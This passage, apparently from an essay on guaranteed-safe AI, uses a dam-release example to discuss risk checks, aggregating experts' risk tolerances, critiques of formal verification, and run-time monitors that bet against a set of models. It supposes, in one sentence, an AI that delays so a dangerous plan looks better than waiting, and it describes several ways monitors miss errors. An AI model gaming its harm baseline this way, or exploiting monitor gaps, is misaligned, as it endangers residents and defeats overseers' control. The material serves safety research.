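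This supports a rule under which one documented warning can block a plan and, say, two independent inspections are needed to lift the block. The rule also means the electricity company would have to corrupt two inspectors instead of one. But the rule depends on K being large.

### When waiting can also kill

Now suppose the storm has arrived, and without a release there is a 30% chance that the reservoir will spill over the top of the dam. The worst-case rule still blocks the slow release, because 4.8% exceeds its 4% limit, and this would leave the valley with a risk about six times as high. K is now well below 1 for this plan, so the reason for demanding extra evidence before acting no longer applies.

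Listing "the dam may overflow" as a hazard doesn't fix the rule, because the store then contains one hazard for acting and another for waiting, both hard to remove, and the checker blocks everything. Similarly, Gopinath (2026) points out in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* that if a specification lists only what a system may do, a system that refuses every useful task satisfies it. Gopinath therefore wants a second list of behaviours that the system must be able to carry out. For the dam, this could include lowering the reservoir before it reaches a certain level. But a system that can release water may not do so in time, so the specification also needs a deadline.

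The more direct solution is to treat waiting as another plan and estimate its risk. Dalrymple's sample specification measured harm against doing nothing, and Ammann's thesis keeps that baseline. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues' guardrail also compares an action with abstaining. It withholds its answer if the action raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. The slow release lowers the log-odds from about −0.8 to −3.0, so it would pass.

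Judging a plan against doing nothing can reward delay. An AI aiming for a fast release could let the reservoir fill until even a dangerous plan looked better than waiting, so overseers need to act before that point. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) defines a safe set as the states from which failure can still be avoided, and proposes a guardrail that steers the AI towards a recovery action instead of only refusing. While the reservoir is several metres below the top, the operators have time for another inspection. Once waiting would take the dam out of the safe set, the guardrail should start the slow release. This only works if the model correctly identifies where the safe set ends.

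So the rule about removing hazards seems sound only for decisions that can wait. During the storm, the operators should compare the worst-case risk of each option, including doing nothing, and choose the option with the lowest.

### Disagreement about acceptable risk

Two experts can vote against a release from the dam for different reasons. One may think the risk is one in a thousand, while the other may think it is one in a million but consider even that too high. The operators can tell these reasons apart by asking every expert whether they would approve the release if the risk were one in ten thousand. If the answers match, the experts disagree about how risky the release is. If the answers differ, they disagree at least partly about how much risk is acceptable.

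Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally determine the risk criteria. They mention societal risk curves, which set how often per year a society will accept accidents of each size. Engineers can estimate the chance that a release floods ten houses, but the people in those houses have a better claim to say what chance is tolerable.

Voting works reasonably well when the group has to choose a single number. If each resident names a maximum risk, the group can adopt the median. A resident who exaggerates by naming one in a billion instead of one in a million doesn't change the median. But if most residents live on the hill, the median largely leaves out the views of the few beside the river, who would bear nearly all of the risk.

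Bargaining can take the strength of people's interests into account. The formulas Ammann wants would also have to work with incomplete information about people's attitudes to risk. The best-known formula, John Nash's, multiplies the parties' gains over having no agreement and picks the option with the largest product. Suppose a strict limit is worth 8 to the town and 2 to the electricity company, a middle one is worth 6 and 5, and a loose one 1 and 9. If no agreement is worth nothing to either, the products are 16, 30 and 9, so the formula picks the middle limit. But if the law allows the company to use the loose limit until they agree, the company would lose by accepting either alternative, so the town gains nothing. The town could change this by paying for part of the lost electricity, though many people would find that unfair. Whoever decides what happens without an agreement therefore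 has a lot of influence over the limit.

### When every version leaves something out

All the rules so far depend on at least one retained version being close to the truth. If no expert has realised that water can reach the village through the groundwater, a plan can pass the check under every version and still flood the village. Bengio and colleagues' bound doesn't hold in this case either, because it requires the true theory to be among the candidates.

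Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification for AI safety, argued in 2024 that predicting whether a virus will harm people would require a molecular simulation of an entire body. Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* replies that a model can be sound without being exact, as long as it allows for everything that could really happen. Showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell would be enough to show that it can't infect people, though this test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Similarly, proving that a river will stay below the nearest doorstep doesn't require predicting its exact level.

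Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible, and asked for a demonstration. Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommends it for well-understood systems such as electricity grids. A dam is somewhere in between, because engineers understand gates and rivers well but can't predict who will be walking along the bank. Even a model meant to allow for everything that could happen will leave out the groundwater if nobody thinks to include it.

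The other part of the reply is run-time monitoring. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a deployed system has to keep checking whether the assumptions behind its approval still hold. Hatfield-Dodds supports such monitoring but says a real guarantee would make it pointless. He has a point about the word "guarantee", but the proof is only conditional on the model, so it is sensible to test the model.

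#### Betting against the model

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, show how to monitor a whole set of models at once. Their monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new observation. Each bet must have an average payoff of at most 1 per unit staked under every distribution in the set. The monitor raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 20. If the set contains the true model, its wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

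In one example, an agent tries to step to the right in a world with wind, and the models put its chance of success between 65% and 85%. A bet that multiplies the money by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure is fair under these models, because even at 85% the average payoff is only 0.995 times the stake. If the true chance is 95%, the money grows by about 4.6% a step in the long run and reaches 20 times its starting amount in around 67 steps. That takes about a minute with a reading every second but nearly three days with a reading every hour, and the storm would be over by then.

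Kurečka and colleagues tested monitors in 925 cases across 23 simulated environments, and their new design detected errors faster than earlier ones. They also show that a monitor can miss a systematic error if it tracks the wrong features of the data. Disagreement makes detection harder too. If another expert had allowed for any chance of success up to 95%, the set would have included the true value and the monitor would have had nothing to detect. Keeping more rival models makes approval more cautious, but fewer observations then count as surprising.

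An alarm is useless if it comes too late for anyone to intervene. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that every monitored assumption have a threshold, a required response, a deadline and someone responsible for it. It warns that monitors can fail because of stale data, gaps in coverage or too many alerts. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that one faulty sensor can mislead both the system that approves an action and the fallback for when that action goes wrong. If the release plan and the emergency plan rely on the same gauge, adding a second gauge may help more than improving the monitor.

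Switching everything off usually isn't an option. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which needs a backup controller that can bring it to a safe stop. Ammann describes a design in which the checker lets the main AI continue only while a simpler controller could still recover from its next moves. For the dam, the AI could begin by opening the gate a little, while the operators can still close it, and comparing how far the gate bends with what each expert predicted.
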